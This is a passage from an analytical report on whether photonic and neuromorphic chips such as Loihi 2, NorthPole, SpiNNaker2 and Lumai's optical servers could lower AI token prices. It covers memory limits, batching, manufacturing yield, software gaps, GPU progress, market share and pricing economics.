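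About 35% of the weights in the Loihi 2 model are zero, and the chip saves energy by skipping them. The zeros still take up memory, because listing the positions of the remaining weights would take about 7.5 times more memory than storing the whole grid of weights.

NorthPole has the same difficulty. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a 120-billion-weight OpenAI model would need 440 cards in 28 servers. At that density, a trillion weights would take about 3,700 cards. Even the 8-billion-weight model uses 84 chips of 800 square millimeters each, which together cover about the area of a whole silicon wafer. At 4 bits per weight, the same model would fill only a twentieth of an H100's memory. NorthPole's older manufacturing process makes its silicon cheaper, but that much silicon could still cost more than the energy it saves.

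Mixture-of-experts models make the trade-off worse. Most of their weights go unused for any one token. A GPU stores these weights cheaply in ordinary memory, but a neuromorphic system has to store them next to computing units, which then sit idle.

### Why batching weakens the advantage in data centers

Local memory saves the most when a chip serves one user. With many users, batching spreads each fetch of the weights over many tokens, so local memory saves less. IBM's 2024 measurements show this effect.

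| GPU and number of users | Tokens per second per card | Milliseconds per token for each user | NorthPole's energy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 1 user | 406 | 2.5 | 72.7 × |
| H100, 16 users | 3,347 | 4.8 | 8.8 × |
| A100, 64 users | 3,190 | 20.1 | 5.3 × |
| L4, 64 users | 1,381 | 46.3 | 2.2 × |

The L4 is a small NVIDIA card that draws 72 watts. With 64 users, it still gives each about 22 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. An operator who wants the cheapest tokens would choose a setting like this, where NorthPole's advantage is about a thirtieth of the headline figure.

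NorthPole can also serve several users at once, but its on-chip memory limits how many. The 84-card system had room for 28 conversations of 2,048 tokens or 14 of 4,096, and the longer conversations halved its output. Either way, the total is about 57,000 tokens, so the 140,000-token median prompt in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions would not fit.

Customers who pay for speed are a better market. No GPU in IBM's test matched NorthPole's 0.99 milliseconds per token, even with four cards working for one user. But as with Cerebras and Groq, selling fast tokens at a premium does little to lower the price of ordinary ones.

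### Small models on devices

Batching is rarely possible on a phone, a hearing aid or a robot, because each normally serves one person at a time. The models these devices run are also small enough to fit on a few chips. Patel and Singh therefore expect the realistic near-term use of neuromorphic chips to be running small models on such devices. BrainChip, whose Akida chip runs spiking networks on milliwatts of power, is developing a version for language models with about 1.2 billion weights.

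Using less energy matters on such devices because their batteries are small, but it saves little money. Loihi 2 uses about 0.11 kilowatt-hours to generate a million tokens, and the Jetson at its most efficient uses about 0.20. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes for data centers, the difference is worth 0.7 cents. A household might pay two or three times that rate, which would raise the saving to only a cent or two.

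A device that listens all day and writes a few sentences spends nearly all its time waiting, so its chip must draw almost no power when idle to be useful. Some neuromorphic chips meet this requirement. Xu and colleagues cite a vision chip, Speck, that draws 0.42 milliwatts when idle. The Loihi 2 system, however, drew roughly 17 watts, more than the Jetson's 15-watt maximum.

Tokens generated on a device could still affect the market, because users don't buy them from a data center. Small conventional chips can run the same models, though, so a neuromorphic chip's effect would be limited to the users it added.

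### The proponents' case

Supporters of neuromorphic chips expect AI models to change. If developers trained models in which most values were zero, the chips could skip most of the computation. Models that keep a running summary of the conversation also suit the chips, because these models use the same energy for each token, while a transformer uses more as the conversation gets longer. Xu and colleagues see their model as a guide for designers of future chips rather than a product for current ones.

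The argument is correct but incomplete, because sparser models would also help GPUs. NVIDIA's recent chips already speed up models in which two of every four weights are zero, and replacing the KV cache with a running summary would save memory on GPUs too. Neuromorphic chips would still have an advantage with irregular patterns of zeros, which GPUs handle poorly.

Larger systems partly solve the capacity problem. Darwin Monkey, a Chinese machine with 960 chips, has more than 100 billion connections and draws about 2 kilowatts, so ten of them could in principle hold a trillion weights using about 20 kilowatts. Adding chips need not slow a model down much. Abreu and colleagues found that the time per step on Loihi 2 stopped growing after about five chips, because each chip sends only one short list of numbers to the next.

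DeBole and colleagues at IBM argue that models with fewer than 10 billion weights already approach much larger ones on targeted tasks, and that businesses will increasingly use them. If so, the chip count matters much less. Market data from 2026 is mixed. Customers moved to cheaper models, but most spending on OpenRouter still went to expensive ones.

### Who is selling chips

Loihi 2 is still a research chip, which Intel makes available to members of its research community. In late 2025, DeBole and colleagues still called NorthPole a research prototype, although they had connected it to IBM's commercial AI platform.

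Sparxity has the clearest evidence of sales. In October 2026, it announced its new name and a multi-million-dollar installation at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, with 656,640 cores on 4,320 SpiNNaker2 chips (Sparxity, 2026). *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company claims large improvements in solving sparse systems of equations, in optimization and in the energy use of machine learning, and that it is expanding from neuromorphic computing into AI inference. The installation gives Sparxity a reference customer, but supercomputing centers buy new designs partly to study them, so the sale is weak evidence about the cost of a token.

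Sparxity says it has built 70,000 chips, installed 12 racks, won 30 customers and raised $90 million (Peddie 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*). For comparison, the one-gigawatt data center in Epoch AI's model would hold about 8,000 racks of GPUs.

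## From a working chip to a lower market price

Photonic and neuromorphic chips both exist as working hardware, but neither produces a noticeable share of the tokens that customers buy. After a chip works in the laboratory, its maker still has to manufacture it reliably, package it, connect it to memory and a host computer, write its software, test it on real work and win large orders. A chip can stall at any of these steps while GPUs keep improving.

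### Making the chip and connecting it

A factory's yield is the share of its chips that work. If each chip costs $1,000 to make and half fail, each working chip costs $2,000. High yields are hard to reach with photonic chips because silicon alone doesn't make good lasers or detectors. In *Written Evidence Submitted by the Institute of Photonics, University of Strathclyde*, Strain, Hurtado and colleagues told a British parliamentary committee that photonic AI hardware will have to combine silicon with materials such as germanium, silicon nitride and lithium niobate. They wrote that Britain can design and prototype such chips but lacks a complete chain from materials to large-scale manufacture, packaging and testing.

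The more chips a package contains, the more likely it is that at least one will fail to join correctly. Lightmatter's photonic processor has six. If each chip joins correctly 95% of the time, 74% of the packages work, and at 90% only 53% do. Conventional chipmakers have the same problem. McKinsey reports that hybrid bonding, which joins chips directly through copper pads, has good yields in two-layer stacks. Nobody has yet used it at scale with high yields on memory stacks of 12 or 16 layers, although Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all license the technology.

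The rest of the computer can then cancel much of the chip's advantage. Lumai's optical servers handle prefill and leave decode to ordinary chips, according to Photonics Online. Epoch AI's model of a 72-GPU Blackwell rack gives an idea of what that could save. The model covers requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, served in large batches:

1. Prefill takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request. Decode takes about 0.5 milliseconds of arithmetic and 0.5 of memory reading.
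2. The rack does arithmetic and reads memory at the same time, so a request takes 1.5 milliseconds. Without prefill it would take 0.5, and output would triple.
3. Real GPUs don't reach their rated speeds. Epoch AI's comparison with benchmark runs puts them at 65% of rated arithmetic speed and 30% of rated memory bandwidth. The times become 2.3 milliseconds for arithmetic and 1.7 for memory.
4. Without prefill, memory is the limit, and output rises only about 1.4-fold.

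The GPU cost of a request would then fall by 28%, not counting the cost of the optical servers. Speculative decoding would ease the memory limit and recover some of the larger gain. But coding agents reuse most of each prompt from a cache, which leaves less prefill to move.

### Software

The best evidence on software comes from Golden and colleagues, who tested three GPUs and five other accelerators, including ones from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. All eight are digital and already on the market, so software would probably be a bigger obstacle for a photonic or neuromorphic newcomer.

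Most developers write models with PyTorch, a programming library with more than 3,000 operations. SambaNova's and Groq's software each support a few hundred. On the Groq machines that the team could use directly, the missing operations included PyTorch's standard attention function and its basic matrix multiplication. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of coordination, with repeated compiler problems. Even then, only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand would run.

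Compiling a model (translating it into instructions for a particular chip) took up to 5,000 times as long on the newer accelerators as on GPUs, and could take more than 75 minutes on Groq's machines. That hardly matters to an operator who runs one model for months, but it is a serious nuisance for a team that changes its model every day.

Immature software mostly affected whether a model would run at all. Groq's speed did not change measurably over six months and 13 software versions, and Golden and colleagues attribute most of the speed differences between platforms to hardware. But software also affects speed, since switching off the best software optimizations on an H100 slowed it by a factor of up to 2.14.

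A chipmaker can spare its customers these problems by running the chips itself and selling tokens. Golden and colleagues, for example, accessed the larger Llama models on Cerebras and Groq through the companies' online services. But the chipmaker then has to pay for the data center.

AI may also make it easier to write software for new chips. Golden and colleagues expect language models to write optimized code for them in a fraction of the time engineers need, and McKinsey makes a similar point. But AI can write faster code for GPUs too. Peddie, in *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?*, still calls the software gap the main obstacle for photonic processors. Buyers would have to rewrite their software and check numerical precision, and he says no photonic company has solved this at scale.

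### Britain's test racks

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, runs Scaling Compute, a programme meant to take unconventional chips through these steps. ARIA launched it in 2024 with 12 projects and has committed nearly £100 million. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) gives the target as cutting the cost of running large-scale AI by a factor of more than 1,000. The original target, given in the call for proposals *Scaling Compute* (2025), was a 1,000-fold cut in the hardware cost of training large models, without relying mainly on the most advanced chip factories.

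The change came because ARIA's benchmark tasks no longer matched what AI companies were doing. In *Moving Targets in AI*, programme director Suraj Bramhavar (2025) explains that ARIA chose training because companies were already focusing so heavily on inference. Then OpenAI released models that improve their answers by running inference repeatedly, and DeepSeek found large savings in training through better algorithms.

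Bramhavar asked the research teams whether to replace the cost target with a hardware measure such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly chose to keep the cost target because hardware specifications leave out too much. ARIA then offered up to £2 million for a team to keep measuring what current models cost on commercial hardware, with quarterly reports until September 2027.

In February 2026 ARIA launched the Scaling Inference Lab, run by the non-profit CommonAI, to address the remaining gap between a chip on a bench and a working system. CommonAI (2026) announced a first grant of £16 million out of a planned £50 million, and in June the government added at least £20 million. The Lab plans a new rack every six months, each containing one unproven technology. Outside users run AI models on each rack so that the Lab can compare the whole system with commercial ones.

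| Cluster | Partner | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quettaflop AI | Splitting a model across cheap and older GPUs |
| 2 | Callosum | Dividing work among different kinds of accelerator |
| 3 | Oriole Networks | Optical switching between chips |
| 4 | Lumai | Computing with light |

Only the fourth would test a photonic processor, and none uses a neuromorphic chip. Oriole's cluster connects AMD GPUs and is the company's first commercial deployment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oriole Networks deploys photonic AI network in first commercial rollout with AMD* (2026).

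ARIA's September 2026 account of the Lab describes the experiments but gives no measured costs or energy figures. Lumai's cluster followed in November, with a press release claiming up to 90% less data center power and a total cost of ownership about a tenth that of GPUs. The cost claim can hold only for prefill, because decode stays on other chips. ARIA's chief science and technology officer, David Lewis, called Lumai's system the most mature optical computing platform the agency had evaluated, but this compares it only with other optical systems, not with GPUs.

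The Lab can produce evidence, but its budget is too small to win market share. Its £70 million would buy about 36 racks of Blackwell GPUs at $2.6 million each, while the four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

### Large orders

Buyers of AI hardware want proof that a system works at scale, and a chipmaker needs large orders to reach that scale. Lumai is still at the trial stage and has offered its first server, Iris Nova, for evaluation since April 2026.

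The large orders have gone to optical links. In August, Lumilens, an American maker of these links, came out of secrecy with a multi-billion-dollar supply deal, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Lumilens Leaves Stealth Mode*. Photonics Online's *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Lightmatter, which sells links and not its photonic processor, showed a switch and an accelerator server with its links built in, both following an open industry standard.

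### How a lead shrinks

A chip that beats today's GPU will compete with a later one. If it has an advantage of r today, GPUs improve g times a year, and the chip reaches the market in L years, then:

advantage at launch = r ÷ g^L

With r = 10, g = 1.4 and L = 4, this gives 2.6, the figure from the earlier example about energy efficiency. A g of 1.4 may be too low for cost, because Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The next table applies these rates to a tenfold advantage.

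| Yearly GPU improvement | Left after 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 × | 5.4 × | 2.9 × | 1.6 × |
| 1.40 × | 5.1 × | 2.6 × | 1.3 × |
| 1.49 × | 4.5 × | 2.0 × | 0.9 × |
| 1.66 × | 3.6 × | 1.3 × | 0.5 × |

At the central estimate, the lead over GPUs halves by the end of the second year and disappears in just under six years. Golden and colleagues spent a year and a half on one Llama model, which is long enough for GPUs to become 1.8 times as cost-effective.

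The formula somewhat understates the new chip's lead because it leaves out any improvement to the design before launch. If the chip also improved by 20% a year, a tenfold lead would be 4.2-fold after four years. Epoch AI's trend also measures gains in arithmetic, while decode depends more on memory. Even if the new chip didn't improve before launch, a 100-fold lead would still be 20-fold after four years.

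The trend leaves out software, which improves GPUs that operators already own. NVIDIA reports that software alone raised training performance nearly tenfold in six months for one model. A gain that large suggests that the initial setup was poorly tuned. *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks* (Rojas, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin rack set records in six of seven tests in the latest round of MLPerf Training, a standard industry benchmark, with as many GPUs as the previous rack. Both are training results, so they are only a rough guide to inference.

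NVIDIA can also adopt a rival's idea. According to Peddie, NVIDIA acquired Groq's technology and added it to Vera Rubin as a coprocessor because its own system lacked the bandwidth for very fast answers. A startup whose advantage is placing memory close to the arithmetic units now has to beat a GPU system that includes such memory.

### How many tokens would have to move

Suppose that a share s of all tokens runs on chips that are k times cheaper per token. The average cost becomes:

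new average ÷ old average = (1 − s) + s ÷ k

If a tenth of tokens run on chips that produce them at a tenth of the cost, the average cost per token falls by 9%, to 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 of its previous level. If the chips' cost advantage shrinks to twofold, as the central estimate implies it will after four years, the fall is 5%.

| Share of tokens on the new chips | Fall in average cost, 10 times cheaper | Fall in average cost, 2 times cheaper |
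|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% |

The share of tokens the new chips produce matters more than how much cheaper they are to run. If they produced a tenth of all tokens, even chips that cost nothing to run would lower the average cost per token by only 10%.

Epoch AI counts about 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. A tenth of the world's AI computing power was therefore equal to about 850,000 Blackwells. World capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, so by the end of 2026 a tenth would equal about 2.9 million.

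### A tenfold gain beside the yearly price fall

*The Price of Progress* puts the fall in the price of a fixed level of performance at five- to tenfold a year. The number of years of that trend that a one-time gain is worth is:

years = log(gain) ÷ log(yearly fall)

By this calculation, a tenfold gain equals 1.4 years of price decline if prices fall fivefold a year, or 1 year if they fall tenfold a year. The twofold gain equals 4 to 5 months of decline, and the 9% saving from the market-share example equals two to three weeks.

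At a rate of five- to tenfold a year, prices would fall 1,000-fold, the same factor as ARIA's target, in 3 to 4.3 years, which is about as long as the programme lasts. Bramhavar accepts that algorithms improve this fast, and says that new hardware should either add to their gains or make new kinds of algorithm possible.

Savings from photonic hardware could add to those from better models and software, because a smaller model would also run more cheaply on a photonic chip. Most of the yearly price fall comes from models, software and competition, so gains from new chips should also be compared with GPU progress alone. At 49% a year, GPUs would take almost six years to achieve a tenfold gain. If the other sources of cheaper tokens slowed down, a gain of that size would matter much more than it appears to when compared with the whole price trend.

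### When a lower cost becomes a lower price

Suppose GPUs produce a million tokens for $1.00 and a new chip produces them for 10 cents, but there are only enough new chips to meet a tenth of demand. Customers still need GPUs for the rest, and GPU operators won't sell below $1.00 for long, so the price stays near $1.00. The average cost falls by 9%, and whoever owns or makes the new chips keeps the difference. Competition brings the price toward 10 cents only when the new chips can meet nearly all demand.

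Sellers charge separately for input and output tokens, so cheap optical prefill might lower input prices first, while output prices stay the same.

New chips could also lower prices by pushing NVIDIA to charge less. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA's GPUs carry a relatively high profit margin. Servers account for 60% of a data center's spending, so if competition forced server prices down by 20%, tokens would cost 12% less to produce, even for operators that never bought the competing chips. A rival that ships a few hundred racks is unlikely to force such a cut.

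How much a saving lowers the price also depends on the seller's margin. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI sells its GPT models at a gross margin of about 50%, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost. GPT-5.5 sells for $30 per million output tokens and Kimi for $4. If that guess is right, GPT-5.5 costs about $15 per million tokens to produce, so a 9% saving is worth $1.35 and would lower the price by 4.5% if OpenAI passed on all of it. The same percentage saving could lower Kimi's price by nearly 9%, and rivals who run the same open model would force Moonshot to pass it on.

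Companies that build products on these models often have no spare profit margin. McKinsey estimates that inference costs would have to fall severalfold before most business applications earned sustainable profits. Many sellers would probably use a modest saving to reduce their losses before cutting prices.

Subscribers may never see a lower price. According to Epoch AI, the main subscriptions have mostly kept their nominal prices, and providers have added more expensive tiers. The price cuts have gone to developers, who pay by the token. Subscribers benefit from cheaper tokens through better models or higher usage limits.

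When capacity is scarce, the price depends on what customers will pay, not on what a token costs to make. A cheaper chip then lowers prices only by adding capacity. A 10% increase in the world's capacity equals about four weeks of its normal growth. How much the added capacity lowers the price also depends on demand. If a 1% price cut leads customers to buy 2% more, sellers can sell 10% more tokens by cutting the price about 5%.

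It's unclear how scarce capacity is. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that a shortage was near or had already begun, because token use is growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. It cited Anthropic's lower usage limits at peak hours as a sign. But the 3.4-fold figure applies only if everyone keeps using the same model. Smaller models and better software add a roughly threefold yearly gain, which raises capacity growth to about tenfold, matching the growth in use. Shortages are therefore most likely for the largest models and longest prompts, where customers can't switch to smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell GPUs could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

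**When cheaper tokens raise demand**, customers get more for their money but may not spend less. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day. That buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. A team that switched to Kimi K2.6 could use five times as many tokens for the same bill. If the extra use also ran on GPUs, it would push up GPU rents and cancel part of the saving. A new chip avoids this only if its maker can produce enough of them to meet the added demand.

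### Forecasts of when the chips will arrive

Most of the people who forecast arrival dates have something to sell or a budget to defend.

| Who | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Q.ANT | Commercial photonic systems in the second half of 2027 | Sells them |
| Neurophos | Photonic chip ships in 2028, as Peddie reports | Will sell it |
| Lightmatter | Photonic computing is for "tomorrow", with no date | Sells optical links |
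| Bramhavar | Technologies that will matter over about a decade | ARIA funds them |
| Strain and colleagues | Not "a single, near-term solution" to AI's energy use | Want public money for a prototyping center |
| Patel and Singh | Photonics not ready for the largest models in 2026, neuromorphic chips on small devices first | Reviewers of the field |
| Peddie | Neither kind displaces NVIDIA before 2028 at the earliest | Consultant on the chip industry |
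| McKinsey | An option in 2030 or later | Advises chip companies |

Caution is most persuasive when it goes against the forecaster's interests. Strain and colleagues would benefit from promising quick results, but they did not promise them. Lightmatter's view carries weight because the company has built the most complex photonic processor, although it also wants customers to buy links now.

The dates conflict less than they seem to because developers give the year they will ship a first product, while McKinsey gives the period when the technology might become a real option for the market. Peddie's estimate falls in between. He thinks NVIDIA's use of Groq's technology gives it three to five years, until about 2029 to 2031, before memory limits force a deeper change. He sees photonic processors as the more direct long-term challenger in data centers and expects neuromorphic chips to serve a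 different market of sensors and small devices.

McKinsey ranks four other measures higher because they can cut costs sooner. By its estimates, model optimization (storing weights in fewer bits and removing unneeded weights) cuts the cost of a token by 85% to 95%. Stacking memory and processors directly on each other cuts it by 80% to 90%, and chips customized for inference cut it by 70% to 80%. Co-packaged optics might bring the largest saving in the long run. Together the four could lower costs by a factor of up to 100.

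These estimates look generous. An 85% to 95% cut requires a 7- to 20-fold improvement, but McKinsey credits the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers with only a two- to fourfold gain in throughput. Removing weights would have to provide the rest. Many operators already use 4-bit weights, so today's prices already include part of that saving. But even a tenth of the 100-fold total would match the advantage of a chip that is 10 times cheaper than today's GPU. Some of these savings, such as those from smaller models, would also help a photonic chip, but better packaging and custom electronic chips mostly help its competitors.

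A very successful new chip would also take years to go from its first shipment to a tenth of the market. If it produced 0.1% of the world's tokens in 2028 and tripled its share every year, it would reach 0.9% in 2030 and 8.1% in 2032. Because world capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, its maker would have to increase output about tenfold every year to triple its share.
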